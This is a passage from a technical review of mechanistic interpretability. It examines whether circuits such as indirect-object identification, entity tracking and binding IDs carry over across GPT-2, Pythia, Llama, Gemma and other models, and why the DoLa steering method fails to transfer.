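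The simple rule also only approximates the behaviour. If both names occur twice, discarding the repeated names leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Errors increased, as the rule would suggest, but the model still got most of these sentences right. In a later informal experiment on GPT-2, another researcher compared 128 pairs of sentences in which an extra slot contained either the right name again or a neutral word. Accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%. The effect of a second "Mary" seems to depend on where it appears.

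The choice of names also matters. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) tested GPT-2 small on all of the about 9 million sentences that one of the original sets of templates can produce with the original names, places and objects. The model failed on a noticeable fraction of the names, and it did not do the task for "Lisa". A port that uses a new list of names could therefore lose or gain accuracy for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

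A candidate circuit in a target model should be judged against the source circuit's score under the same procedure. If the candidate keeps 50% of the behaviour under causal scrubbing, it does at least as well as the original circuit on that test. Comparing it with the published 87%, which was measured by a different procedure, would make it look like a failure.

### GPT-2 Medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) mainly wanted to know whether a model reuses the IOI circuit for a different task, naming the colour of one object in a list. GPT-2 small was too poor at the colour task, so they first had to find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has twice as many layers.

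Merullo and colleagues repeated the original procedure on GPT-2 Medium with 1,000 sentences, all of which the model got right. Path patching to the output revealed name movers, including heads 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5. Heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 influenced the name movers' queries, as S-inhibition heads should. The appendix twice lists 13.13 as 13.14, which matters to anyone reusing the index. Duplicate-token and induction heads influenced the S-inhibition heads. The paper concludes that all the components of the original circuit are active in GPT-2 Medium, with "minor differences allowing for better performance".

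One of these differences, the behavior of GPT-2 Medium's only negative mover, head 19.1, doesn't look minor. Like the negative heads in GPT-2 small, it lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to. But those heads attend to "Mary", the right answer, whereas head 19.1 attends to the second "John" and so lowers the logit of the wrong answer. Measured by path patching, it contributes more to the right answer than any other head in the model.

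Merullo and colleagues also found that heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9 determine where head 19.1 attends, and this set barely overlaps with the heads that guide the other movers. GPT-2 Medium therefore seems to reach the answer in two ways, by copying "Mary" and by separately suppressing "John". The researchers suggest that the larger model may have room to keep the two kinds of mover separate, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish that size is the cause.

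Wang and colleagues had already looked briefly at GPT-2 Medium. They also found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of these attended to the two names, which they said suggested "more complex behavior" than in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues stressed how the model differed from GPT-2 small, while Merullo and colleagues, after much more work, stressed how it matched. Neither group hid anything. Merullo and colleagues discuss head 19.1 in their main text and an appendix, but their abstract says only that the circuit reproduces on a larger GPT-2 model.

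The backup heads are harder to assess. Wang and colleagues discovered them in GPT-2 small by ablating all three name movers at once, after which the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Path patching on an intact model can't show that a head would take over after an ablation. Wang and colleagues found the previous-token heads by patching the keys of the induction heads, and none of the three rounds of patching that Merullo and colleagues describe does this. The patching therefore supports the claim that all components carried over, but not for backup name movers or previous-token heads. Merullo and colleagues' evidence also concerns heads one at a time and doesn't include a faithfulness score for the whole circuit.

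Merullo and colleagues do have another kind of evidence, which is in some ways stronger. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. It always named one of the three colours given but often chose the wrong one, and its S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. They forced the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours.

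| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The name movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of GPT-2 small predicts. This tests the port better than a list of matching heads does, because the researchers used that account to predict the effect of a new intervention. They had to know which colours were wrong to intervene, so the result gives some evidence about the mechanism but doesn't offer a practical repair.

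Forcing head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colours helps because the head suppresses what it attends to. The negative heads in GPT-2 small also do this, but nothing suggests that they help that model choose between names. Head 19.1, whose role had changed, contributed almost as much of the improvement as the S-inhibition heads, whose role had stayed the same.

### Pythia

Tigges and colleagues asked whether a circuit stays the same as a model trains. Pythia suits this question because its developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model over about 300 billion tokens of training. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only performance in larger models, up to 12 billion. Besides IOI, Tigges and colleagues used three tasks: choosing a pronoun of the right gender, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

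For IOI they went further and tested the algorithm. At each checkpoint they classified heads by function and asked how much of the work at each step came from heads of a known type:

share = total absolute effect of the classified heads / total absolute effect of all heads acting at that step

They computed this share for three steps: the effect of name movers and suppressing heads on the output, of S-inhibition heads on the name movers, and of duplicate-token and induction heads on the S-inhibition heads. The share was above 70% for the first step and generally above 50% for the other two. It stayed roughly level through training, even when some heads replaced others.

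The three steps and most of the head types were therefore the same from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in every size. The particular heads differed, and larger models needed more components for IOI, apparently because more heads shared each role. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.72, though this came from only a handful of models. Circuits in the smaller models also changed their membership more abruptly.

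The shares are good evidence of stability within a model but weaker evidence of a match with GPT-2 small, partly because the thresholds were loose. On the copying test, Tigges and colleagues only required a name mover to score above 10%. The name movers in GPT-2 small score above 95%, and Wang and colleagues only say that an average head scores below 20%, so a head could pass in Pythia with a copying score that would be unremarkable in GPT-2 small. For the earliest step, Tigges and colleagues used an even looser criterion, an above-average duplicate-token or induction score, and then inspected the heads by hand. They acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that applying the same ones at every checkpoint makes the checkpoints comparable. This argument supports the comparison across training better than the comparison with GPT-2 small.

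A share of just over 50% also means that heads of no known type account for nearly half the effect at that step. Because the formula uses absolute values, a head that works against the right answer counts as much as one that works for it, so the score can't detect a change of sign.

There was such a change. Tigges and colleagues call the suppressing heads copy-suppression heads, a name taken from a later study of how they work. These heads make an earlier word less likely when the model is already about to predict it. In Pythia, both names are strong candidates by the time these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often, "John". As in GPT-2 Medium, this helps the model choose the right name.

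The copy-suppression heads in Pythia also don't use the S-inhibition signal, although the name movers do. So in both ports, the suppressing heads worked at least partly independently of the mechanism that guides the name movers. GPT-2 small, the source of the original description, is the exception among the models examined. Merullo and colleagues didn't test whether head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium suppresses copying in the same sense as the Pythia heads, so that question remains open.

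| Component | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy the right name | Found | Found |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer name movers away from the repeated name | Found | Found |
| Induction heads | Signal the repeat | Found | Found |
| Duplicate-token heads | Signal the repeat | Found | Missing at 160M, found in the larger models |
| Suppressing heads | Lower the right name | Lower the wrong name | Lower the wrong name |
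| Backup name movers | Take over after an ablation | Claimed, but path patching can't show it | Not tested |

Whether the suppressing heads count as a match depends on how one words the claim. The claim that some heads lower the logit of the name they attend to holds in all three columns, but the claim that some heads work against the right answer holds only in the first. Someone who chose the wording after seeing the Pythia results could report either a success or a failure without misstating any measurement.

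The missing duplicate-token heads are less of a problem for the algorithm, because induction heads can signal the repeat instead. The model's size may not explain why the duplicate-token heads are missing. Tigges and colleagues analysed only one training run per size, and Bali and colleagues found that heads differ between runs of the same architecture, especially in the middle layers. Researchers could check this directly using other existing training runs of Pythia-160m.

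Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of the circuit analysis to save compute, but those models may not resemble the smaller ones. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the two largest learned it at a pace closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model. Nobody knows whether their circuits differ too.

The evidence is also uneven across tasks. According to the main text, an appendix briefly analyzes the circuits for both IOI and the date task, but in the preprint the appendix covers only IOI. For the other two tasks, Tigges and colleagues checked only that MLPs still do most of the computation, as earlier studies of other models had found. The conclusion that an algorithm persists across scale therefore rests on one task in one model family. They acknowledge this in their limitations and warn that harder tasks may allow a greater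 variety of solutions, but the paper's title, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, doesn't include these qualifications.

### GPT-Neo

The smallest GPT-Neo model is about the same size as GPT-2 small and can do the IOI task, but it supposedly does so differently, through a series of MLPs. If true, this would be the clearest known case of two similar models solving IOI by different mechanisms, but nobody seems to have written it up.

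The claim goes back to one line in a list of open problems for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability. The list credits an author of the IOI paper with many of its suggested follow-ups, but doesn't identify who made this observation or describe the experiment behind it. *Card View for COP*, a community tracker for the list, repeats that GPT-Neo "seems to do IOI via MLP composition". As of May 2026, it listed no existing work on the problem and nobody working on it. It did list work on a related problem, whether the circuit recurs in copies of GPT-2 small that other researchers trained from different random seeds.

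No full write-up of the GPT-Neo result appears to exist, though an empty tracker entry is weak evidence of this, since people can solve a problem without registering it. Because the original statement of the result is hedged and there is no published analysis to check it against, it would be wrong to cite the result as a failed replication.

The claim is also unclear. An MLP processes each token position separately, so it can't move "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end. Some attention heads must do that in GPT-Neo as well. At most, GPT-Neo's MLPs do some of the intermediate work that heads do in GPT-2 small. The contrast may be smaller than it sounds, because GPT-2 small also needs its later MLPs to do the task. Establishing a real difference would require measuring the MLPs' contribution in both models in the same way.

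A forum discussion suggests how a quick look at GPT-Neo could mislead. The logit lens, a common tool, reads the model's internal state at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. It gives sensible guesses for GPT-2, but for the smallest GPT-Neo it gives extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. One participant thought that it works only if one includes the final layer. If much of the conversion from internal states to predictions happens in that layer, earlier heads might copy "Mary" and still show little direct effect on the output under a measure that skips the MLPs. The MLPs would then appear to be doing the copying. Nobody has shown that this happened, but anyone porting the circuit to GPT-Neo would have to rule it out before reporting a different mechanism.

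Another oddity in the same discussion turned out to be harmless. GPT-Neo's vectors for different tokens looked almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. A participant found that they all share a large constant offset, and that subtracting it reduced the average similarity to 0.0024.

GPT-Neo is also relevant to why backup heads exist. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. GPT-Neo's developers reportedly did not use dropout, so if the guess is right, the model should have few backup heads or none. The researcher who found heads compensating for one another in GPT-Neo's layer 6 thought that compensation still occurs without dropout, but less. Those were induction heads tested on random tokens, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-Neo has backup name movers.

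### Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mamba

The published evidence for newer models mostly concerns a different question. Shao and colleagues learned a mapping from component importance in one model to that in another, and included IOI among their six tasks. They tested whether importance scores from Llama-3's 1-billion-parameter model could identify components that restore the behaviour in the 3-billion-parameter one, but did not look for name movers or S-inhibition heads. The reported scores are again areas under the faithfulness curve.

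| How they chose components in the larger model | IOI score | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random mapping | 0.25 | |
| Direct attribution (scores computed in the larger model itself) | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Learned mapping, trained on other tasks | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Learned mapping, trained on IOI | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The learned mapping could accurately be described as competitive with direct attribution on IOI, or even better, but direct attribution scores only 0.03 above a random mapping on this task. Matching it is therefore little evidence that anything useful has transferred. Averaged over all six tasks, direct attribution scored 0.38, or 0.13 above random, so matching it there is more of an achievement.

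The low scores have several possible explanations. Llama-3 may spread the task over so many components that no small circuit restores performance. The attribution method may be bad at finding the important components. Or the task may depend on components that only work together, so that scoring them one at a time misses their importance. The four numbers are compatible with each of these explanations, so they don't establish whether Llama-3 has the GPT-2 circuit. That would require testing heads for their functions, as Tigges and colleagues did in Pythia. Across tasks, the mapping worked much less well in the Qwen-2.5 family, but a weak mapping between two Qwen models is no better evidence that their mechanisms differ.

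Architecture is one reason to expect differences. In GPT-2 and Pythia, each head has its own queries, keys and values (the values are the content that a head copies). Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but have separate queries. This sharing also complicates patching. Wang and colleagues found the previous-token heads by patching into the keys of the induction heads, and the heads that signal the repeat by patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads. In a model with shared keys and values, such a patch reaches every head in the group unless the software makes a separate copy for each head. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect on one head for an effect on its neighbours.

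That doesn't show that grouped-query attention changes how a model does IOI. Both families use it, so its presence alone can't explain why the mapping worked better in Llama-3 than in Qwen-2.5, although group size might contribute. The families also differ in training data, tokenizers and depth. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without shared keys and values, using several random seeds for each, and look for the same head types in all of them.

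Most of the original claim is about attention heads, so it can't be stated for Mamba, a recurrent architecture that has none. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* partially reverse-engineers how Mamba does the task. Layer 39 appears to be a bottleneck. Convolutions in that layer shift information about each name one position forward, and the layer's recurrent state stores the names in a linear form. The shift resembles what previous-token heads do in GPT-2 small, where information about "John" moves to "went". The resemblance is suggestive, but it covers only one early step of the circuit. Showing that Mamba uses the same algorithm would also require evidence that some part of it detects the repeated name and uses this to keep "John" out of the answer.

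## Entity tracking across Llama, Pythia and Gemma

Entity tracking is the ability to follow facts about the things a text mentions. A test prompt might be "The apple is in Box F, the key is in Box M. Box F contains the", and the right continuation is "apple". Researchers have studied entity tracking in larger and newer models than those used to study IOI. Three studies report that a mechanism recurs in several models, but they tested quite different things, and only one took a circuit from one model and ran it in another.

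### The circuit in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, started with Meta's first-generation Llama-7B. Their prompts list seven boxes with one object each. The object comes before the box label in the list but after it in the question, so the model can't find the answer just by matching a repeated phrase, as an induction head would.

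They located the circuit by path patching, as Wang and colleagues had for IOI, using 300 prompts and altered versions with random boxes, objects and questions. For each path they computed

score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

where p is the probability of the right object. The most negative scores mark the paths that matter most. Working backwards from the output, they found four groups of heads:

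1. Group A acts at the last token of the prompt. These 40 heads attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.
2. Group B also acts at the last token. Its 7 heads change the queries of group A and so determine where group A attends.
3. Group C acts at the box label in the question. Its 20 heads supply the information that group B passes on.
4. Group D acts at the earlier mention of the same label. Its 5 heads attend to the words around it, such as "The apple is in Box F".

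When the model answers, information travels the other way, from group D to group A. Groups B and C mostly pass on the object's place in the list. Prakash and colleagues showed this by patching in activations from a different prompt whose answer was, say, third in its list. The model then tended to name the third object in the original prompt. They couldn't establish what group D does, and named its heads "structure readers" after their attention pattern.

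Path patching ranks heads but gives no cut-off. The researchers kept 90 and then removed those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. They counted a head once for each token position where it acts, so head 11.23 appears in three of the groups. With every other head ablated and all the MLPs left in place, the circuit reached 66% accuracy, the same as the full model.

The circuit doesn't contain everything the model uses. Removing group A reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero but left the full model's accuracy at 19%, so heads outside the circuit can partly make up for the loss.

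### The same heads in three fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic. Goat's developers used LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, while FLoat's training changed the weights directly.

| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random circuits | Faithfulness |
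|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The first three columns of figures are accuracies, and faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. The random circuits had the same number of heads at each token position as the circuit. They are a weak control because they score below the 14% that a model would get by naming one of the seven objects at random. Beating them shows that the 72 heads matter, but not that they are the best 72 in Goat.

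Goat is 16 percentage points more accurate than Llama-7B. The transferred circuit recovers almost all of Llama-7B's original ability but only 7 of those 16 points, a shortfall that is hard to see from its faithfulness of 0.89.

To find the rest, Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, and each circuit had 175 heads. They describe these circuits as approximately supersets of the original and conclude that fine-tuning added components. But by their own counts, each new circuit contains 54 of the 72 original entries, or 75%. They also kept the top 200 heads before pruning in these models, compared with 90 in Llama-7B, so some of the difference in size comes from that choice rather than from fine-tuning.

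Many of the extra heads in Goat's circuit were apparently already useful before the arithmetic training. When the researchers ran that circuit in Llama-7B, it scored 77%, while Llama's own smaller circuit and the full model each scored 66%. Prakash and colleagues suggest that Goat's circuit beats the full model because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer, but that wouldn't explain why it also beats Llama's own circuit.

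The evidence that the heads kept their functions is better. Patching the same heads gave similar results in all four models. When both models were given the same prompt, copying the output of group A heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model.

### Why descendants are an easier test

This last experiment works only because the models are so closely related. Head 21.3 in Vicuna began with the weights of head 21.3 in Llama-7B, and fine-tuning changed them somewhat. The same number therefore still identifies corresponding heads in the two models, and their activations are in nearly the same coordinates. Neither is true of two models trained from different random starting weights.

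Models fine-tuned from the same base are more closely related than ordinary members of a model family. Pythia's developers used the same recipe for Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m but trained each from scratch. Llama-7B, Vicuna, Goat and FLoat all come from a single pretraining run. If that run produced an unusual way of tracking boxes, all four models would have inherited it. The three successful transfers therefore add almost nothing to the original finding as evidence of how often separately trained models arrive at the same mechanism.

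Prakash and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning replaces a mechanism or improves it, and their results answer that question. A negative result was possible and would have been interesting. They acknowledge that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and that they would need more of both to know whether the result is typical.

### Binding IDs in Pythia and Llama

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) compares separately trained model families and studies representations instead of attention heads. In the main task, a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city.

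They propose that the model attaches one internal label to both "Alice" and "France" and another to both "Bob" and "Thailand". They call these labels binding IDs. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label. In their account the label is a vector that the model adds to the representation of the word:

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Here a is the country, k is the number of the pair it belongs to, f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the label. People's names have two corresponding terms.

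Feng and Steinhardt couldn't measure b(k) by itself, but they could estimate the difference between two labels by averaging activations over 500 samples, which cancels out the effect of the particular countries. Adding this difference to one country's activations and subtracting it from the other's should swap the labels, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok.

In Llama-30B, swapping the labels of either the countries or the people reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping both restored it to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between labels matters. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence that the model uses the labels to match people with countries, and the last two results rule out that the intervention just damages the model.

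The labels seem compatible with the list positions that Prakash and colleagues found. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent token positions of names and countries and saw little effect, so the label isn't a token position. In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues found that unrelated text around the list made little difference to the positional signal, but an extra box at the start interfered with it. Both results suggest that the models number the pairs. But neither study showed that the heads in groups B and C read binding IDs, and Prakash and colleagues left the connection for future work.

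### How large is "sufficiently large"?

In their abstract, Feng and Steinhardt report binding IDs in "every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families". They don't define "sufficiently large" by parameter count or minimum accuracy. They tested models of several sizes on prompts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, and plot the results. They write that the interventions work better in larger models, and state in the conclusion that only the larger models had binding IDs.

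So they did publish the failures, but they don't name the sizes that failed, and a reader has to decide from the plot where success begins. Without a threshold the claim is also hard to refute. If someone tested a new 3-billion-parameter model and found no binding IDs, the result could count against the claim or could mean that the model was too small. A version such as "every Pythia model above 2 billion parameters, with at least 80% of answers switching" could fail. (These numbers are invented.)

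It also matters whether the small models' runs were invalid because the models couldn't answer the questions, or were null results, which would suggest that the models bind names to countries in another way. Telling these apart requires each model's accuracy without interventions, which Feng and Steinhardt measured, but they don't discuss the difference.

The comparison by size excludes the largest Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, because of the compute required. That model was also tested on a harder task with an additional reasoning step, where the interventions reduced accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28% and swapping both sets of labels restored it. The omission therefore doesn't look like a hidden failure.

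Training data, rather than size, may also determine whether a model has binding IDs, so two models of the same size could differ. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests a similar binding task in models trained on controlled data. Swapping the labels changed the answer 100% of the time when the training data had no bias linking particular tokens to particular roles, and 44% of the time when this bias was at its maximum. A larger vocabulary also helped.

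Feng and Steinhardt report one exception in the main text and call binding IDs "ubiquitous" but "not universal". In a multiple-choice task whose options came before the question, the instruction-tuned model tulu-13b seemed to tie each letter directly to its option without a shared label. They used tulu-13b because Llama-30B couldn't do the task.

### Swapped boxes in Gemma and Llama

Both of these studies used facts that stay the same throughout the prompt. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, added a swap. Their prompt places a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. It then has an instruction to swap the contents of Boxes R and S, followed by a question about what is in Box R.

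Oh and Demberg found that the models don't rewrite the contents of every box after the swap. When the question comes, the model goes from Box R to the label that originally belonged to Box S and uses that label to retrieve "sock" from the start of the prompt. They call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

They used the groups from Llama-7B as a guide to the roles they might find, added a fifth group for the swap, and searched each of four models separately for heads.

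| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

Oh and Demberg counted an answer as correct if the right object scored highest among the candidates, so the random heads perform at about chance. This makes them a more useful baseline than the random circuits in Llama-7B. For Llama-3.1 8B, the circuit recovers 85% of the full model's accuracy, or 75% of the full model's gain over random heads.

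The circuits are similar in structure but don't match completely. After pruning, the group that anchors the binding was empty in Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.2 3B. Group B selected which earlier position to read from in three of the models, but not in Llama-3.2 3B.

The families differ mainly in how group B makes this selection. If group B matches binding IDs, changing the ID in the query or the IDs in the keys should redirect its attention, and compatible changes to both should cancel out. Oh and Demberg estimated the necessary vectors by averaging, as Feng and Steinhardt had, and measured the change in the log ratio of attention to the new target over attention to the original one.

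| Model | Random direction | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2 9B behaves as the matching account predicts. Attention to the new target rose about 14-fold relative to the original (a change of 2.66 in the log ratio). The score for the new answer rose by 4.25 logits relative to the old one, compared with 0.48 for a random direction. In both Llama models, changing the keys redirected attention, but changing the query had little effect in the intended direction, and the effects of changing both didn't cancel out. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma expresses the binding in both queries and keys, while Llama does so mainly in keys.

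The evidence for the Gemma family is weaker than this suggests. In Gemma-3 12B, the query change raised relative attention only about 1.3-fold. It switched the most-attended binding ID in 4% of prompts, while a random direction did so in 8%. Oh and Demberg write that the query change had the strongest effect on attention in this model, but they report 0.87 in their table for changing only the object keys. They call the pattern weak in the detailed results, but in the abstract they describe the signature in Gemma models as clearly expressed, a description that one Gemma model supports well.

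Llama-3.2 3B often gets the task wrong, but this probably doesn't explain its results, because Oh and Demberg got nearly the same numbers when they repeated the test using only prompts it answered correctly. Group B may not have been the right place to intervene, since it didn't show the expected routing role in this model. Grouped-query attention could also affect the comparison, because changing shared keys may affect heads that changing one query doesn't. Oh and Demberg don't explain how they handled this.

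### What "the mechanism generalises" would mean

The results of the three studies look quite different from one another on Trott's five axes, though all three could be summarised as "the mechanism generalises". Oh and Demberg come close to that wording when they write that binding IDs generalise across families, but they add that the families differ in how queries and keys implement them.

| Axis | Llama-7B circuit in its descendants | Binding IDs in Pythia and Llama | Rebinding in Gemma and Llama |
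|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Match | Match in the larger models | Partial match: the routing role is missing in one model |
| Developmental | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Positional | Match for the heads tested, by exact index | Not tested | No common set of heads tested |
| Relational | Match: the same four groups connect in the same way | Not tested | Partial match: one group is empty in two models |
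| Configurational | Close match: activations can move between models | Both families use added vectors, but nobody compared the vectors across models | Differs between the families |

The studies support different expectations about a new model. For a new fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, a researcher could reasonably start with head 21.3 and expect it to fetch the object. For a large model from an unfamiliar family, Feng and Steinhardt's result suggests that swapping averaged label vectors will swap the answers, but it doesn't show which heads read those vectors. Oh and Demberg's result suggests that a search will find a small circuit with a routing group, but that the researcher shouldn't assume where that group keeps the binding information.

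Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models from unrelated families may converge on the same representations, in which case findings about one would transfer to others. The Gemma and Llama results are compatible with this for binding IDs but are evidence against it for queries and keys.

### Longer lists and removed objects

Two later studies report failures in extending these accounts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested the idea that models retrieve an item by its place in the list, using nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Its lists had up to 20 entries, compared with two or three pairs in Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments. The positional signal worked well at the beginning and end of the list but became unreliable in the middle.

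For Gemma-2 2B, the researchers compared the predictions of several accounts with the model's actual output after an intervention, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An account that relied on exact position scored 0.44 on average, below the 0.50 for treating all the items as equally likely. The score rose to about 0.85 with two added mechanisms, one that finds the answer through the word it was paired with and one that follows a direct pointer to the answer. Letting the positional signal spread to neighbouring items as well raised the score to 0.95.

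The positional account seems to fail if it means exact position, but approximate position seems to explain a good deal. The spread-out positional signal averaged about 0.76 even without the two other mechanisms. The same broad pattern appeared across the three families, so the problem is more that the account doesn't extend to longer lists than that it doesn't port between models.

They also describe the positional mechanism in Llama-7B as having low faithfulness, although Prakash and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 1.00. The 1.00 measures how well the 72 heads recover the model's accuracy. The positional explanation of what those heads do is less complete. In follow-up tests by Prakash and colleagues, patching the heads in group B produced the answer predicted by position at most 38% of the time.

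Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for the four groups in CodeLlama-13B and extended the comparison to Gemma-2 2B. When a prompt put a new object into a box, the model used a similar mechanism for that object as for the original contents, but the heads in groups C and D were mostly different. Yet group D showed the greatest functional similarity when they exchanged activations between the two circuits. Even within one model, comparing lists of heads was a poor way to tell which parts did the same job.

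Removing an object worked differently. Tang and colleagues found evidence that the model marks the object as removed regardless of the box. This predicts mistakes such as leaving out an object that the prompt removes from one box and then puts into another. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1 70B made it only 1% of the time, so the prediction didn't hold in the larger model. Tang and colleagues summarise all three test scenarios as producing high failure rates, "especially for the 13B model". That summary doesn't fit the larger model's result for returned objects, though it does fit the other two scenarios, where the larger model failed 49% and 27% of the time.

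Tang and colleagues also tried to find a more specific circuit for removal and got negative results. It isn't clear whether these are null results or invalid runs, because activation patching is poorly suited to finding a mechanism that keeps the model from mentioning something. The paper discloses the attempts in one sentence of the discussion and gives the details in an appendix, so someone who searched only titles and abstracts for failed ports would miss them.

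## Published failures to replicate, and whether they hold up

In most of the ports described so far, researchers found at least part of what they were looking for, but others have published outright failures. These failures need as much scrutiny as the successes, because a bug in the test can produce the same numbers as a missing mechanism.

### Three steering methods in many models

The broadest set of failures concerns steering methods, which change a model's behaviour while it runs by editing its activations or reweighting its predictions. Each method relies on a claim about how models work internally, so testing it on a new model also tests whether that claim carries over. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It tested DoLa, the method with the clearest results, on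 only ten models.

DoLa's developers wanted to make answers more factual. They assumed that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers, so that a token whose probability rises late is more likely to be right. DoLa therefore scores each candidate token x by

F(x) = log(q_L(x) / q_P(x))

where q_L(x) is the token's probability at the final layer and q_P(x) is the probability it would have if the model stopped at an earlier layer. The method picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, and it ignores tokens that are very unlikely at the final layer.

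The developers had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues used two of the same tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and FACTOR checks whether a model rates the true continuation of a news text highest. The figures are percentages of items on which the model rated the right answer highest.

| Model | TruthfulQA, without DoLa | TruthfulQA, with DoLa | FACTOR, without DoLa | FACTOR, with DoLa |
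|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (original family) | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

Of the nine models outside the original family, only Pythia improved on TruthfulQA by this measure, while five didn't change and three got worse. Pythia got worse on FACTOR. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the table gives the best of the settings that Da Silva and colleagues tried for each model, and they chose the TruthfulQA settings by the TruthfulQA score itself. The new models hadn't all run out of room to improve either, since OLMo started at 25%, about the same as Llama 7B, and stayed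 there.

The rerun also reduced the original result. When DoLa's developers scored answers of several tokens, they treated F as a log-probability. It isn't one, and treating it that way can favour or penalise longer answers. They had reported that DoLa raised the share of probability that goes to true answers, a second TruthfulQA measure, from 41% to 64% for Llama 7B. With proper normalisation, it rose to 52%. Anyone who ported DoLa with the corrected scoring and compared the gain with the published one could have reported a partial failure even if the effect was just as large as in Llama.

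Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa fails because it wrongly assumes that knowledge builds up gradually across layers. In their plots, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stay low and then rise sharply at the same layer, so a comparison with an early layer does little to identify the true answer. But they show this pattern for Llama 7B and Pythia as well as for two models that DoLa didn't help. The pattern therefore casts doubt on the rationale for DoLa but doesn't explain why the method worked in some models.

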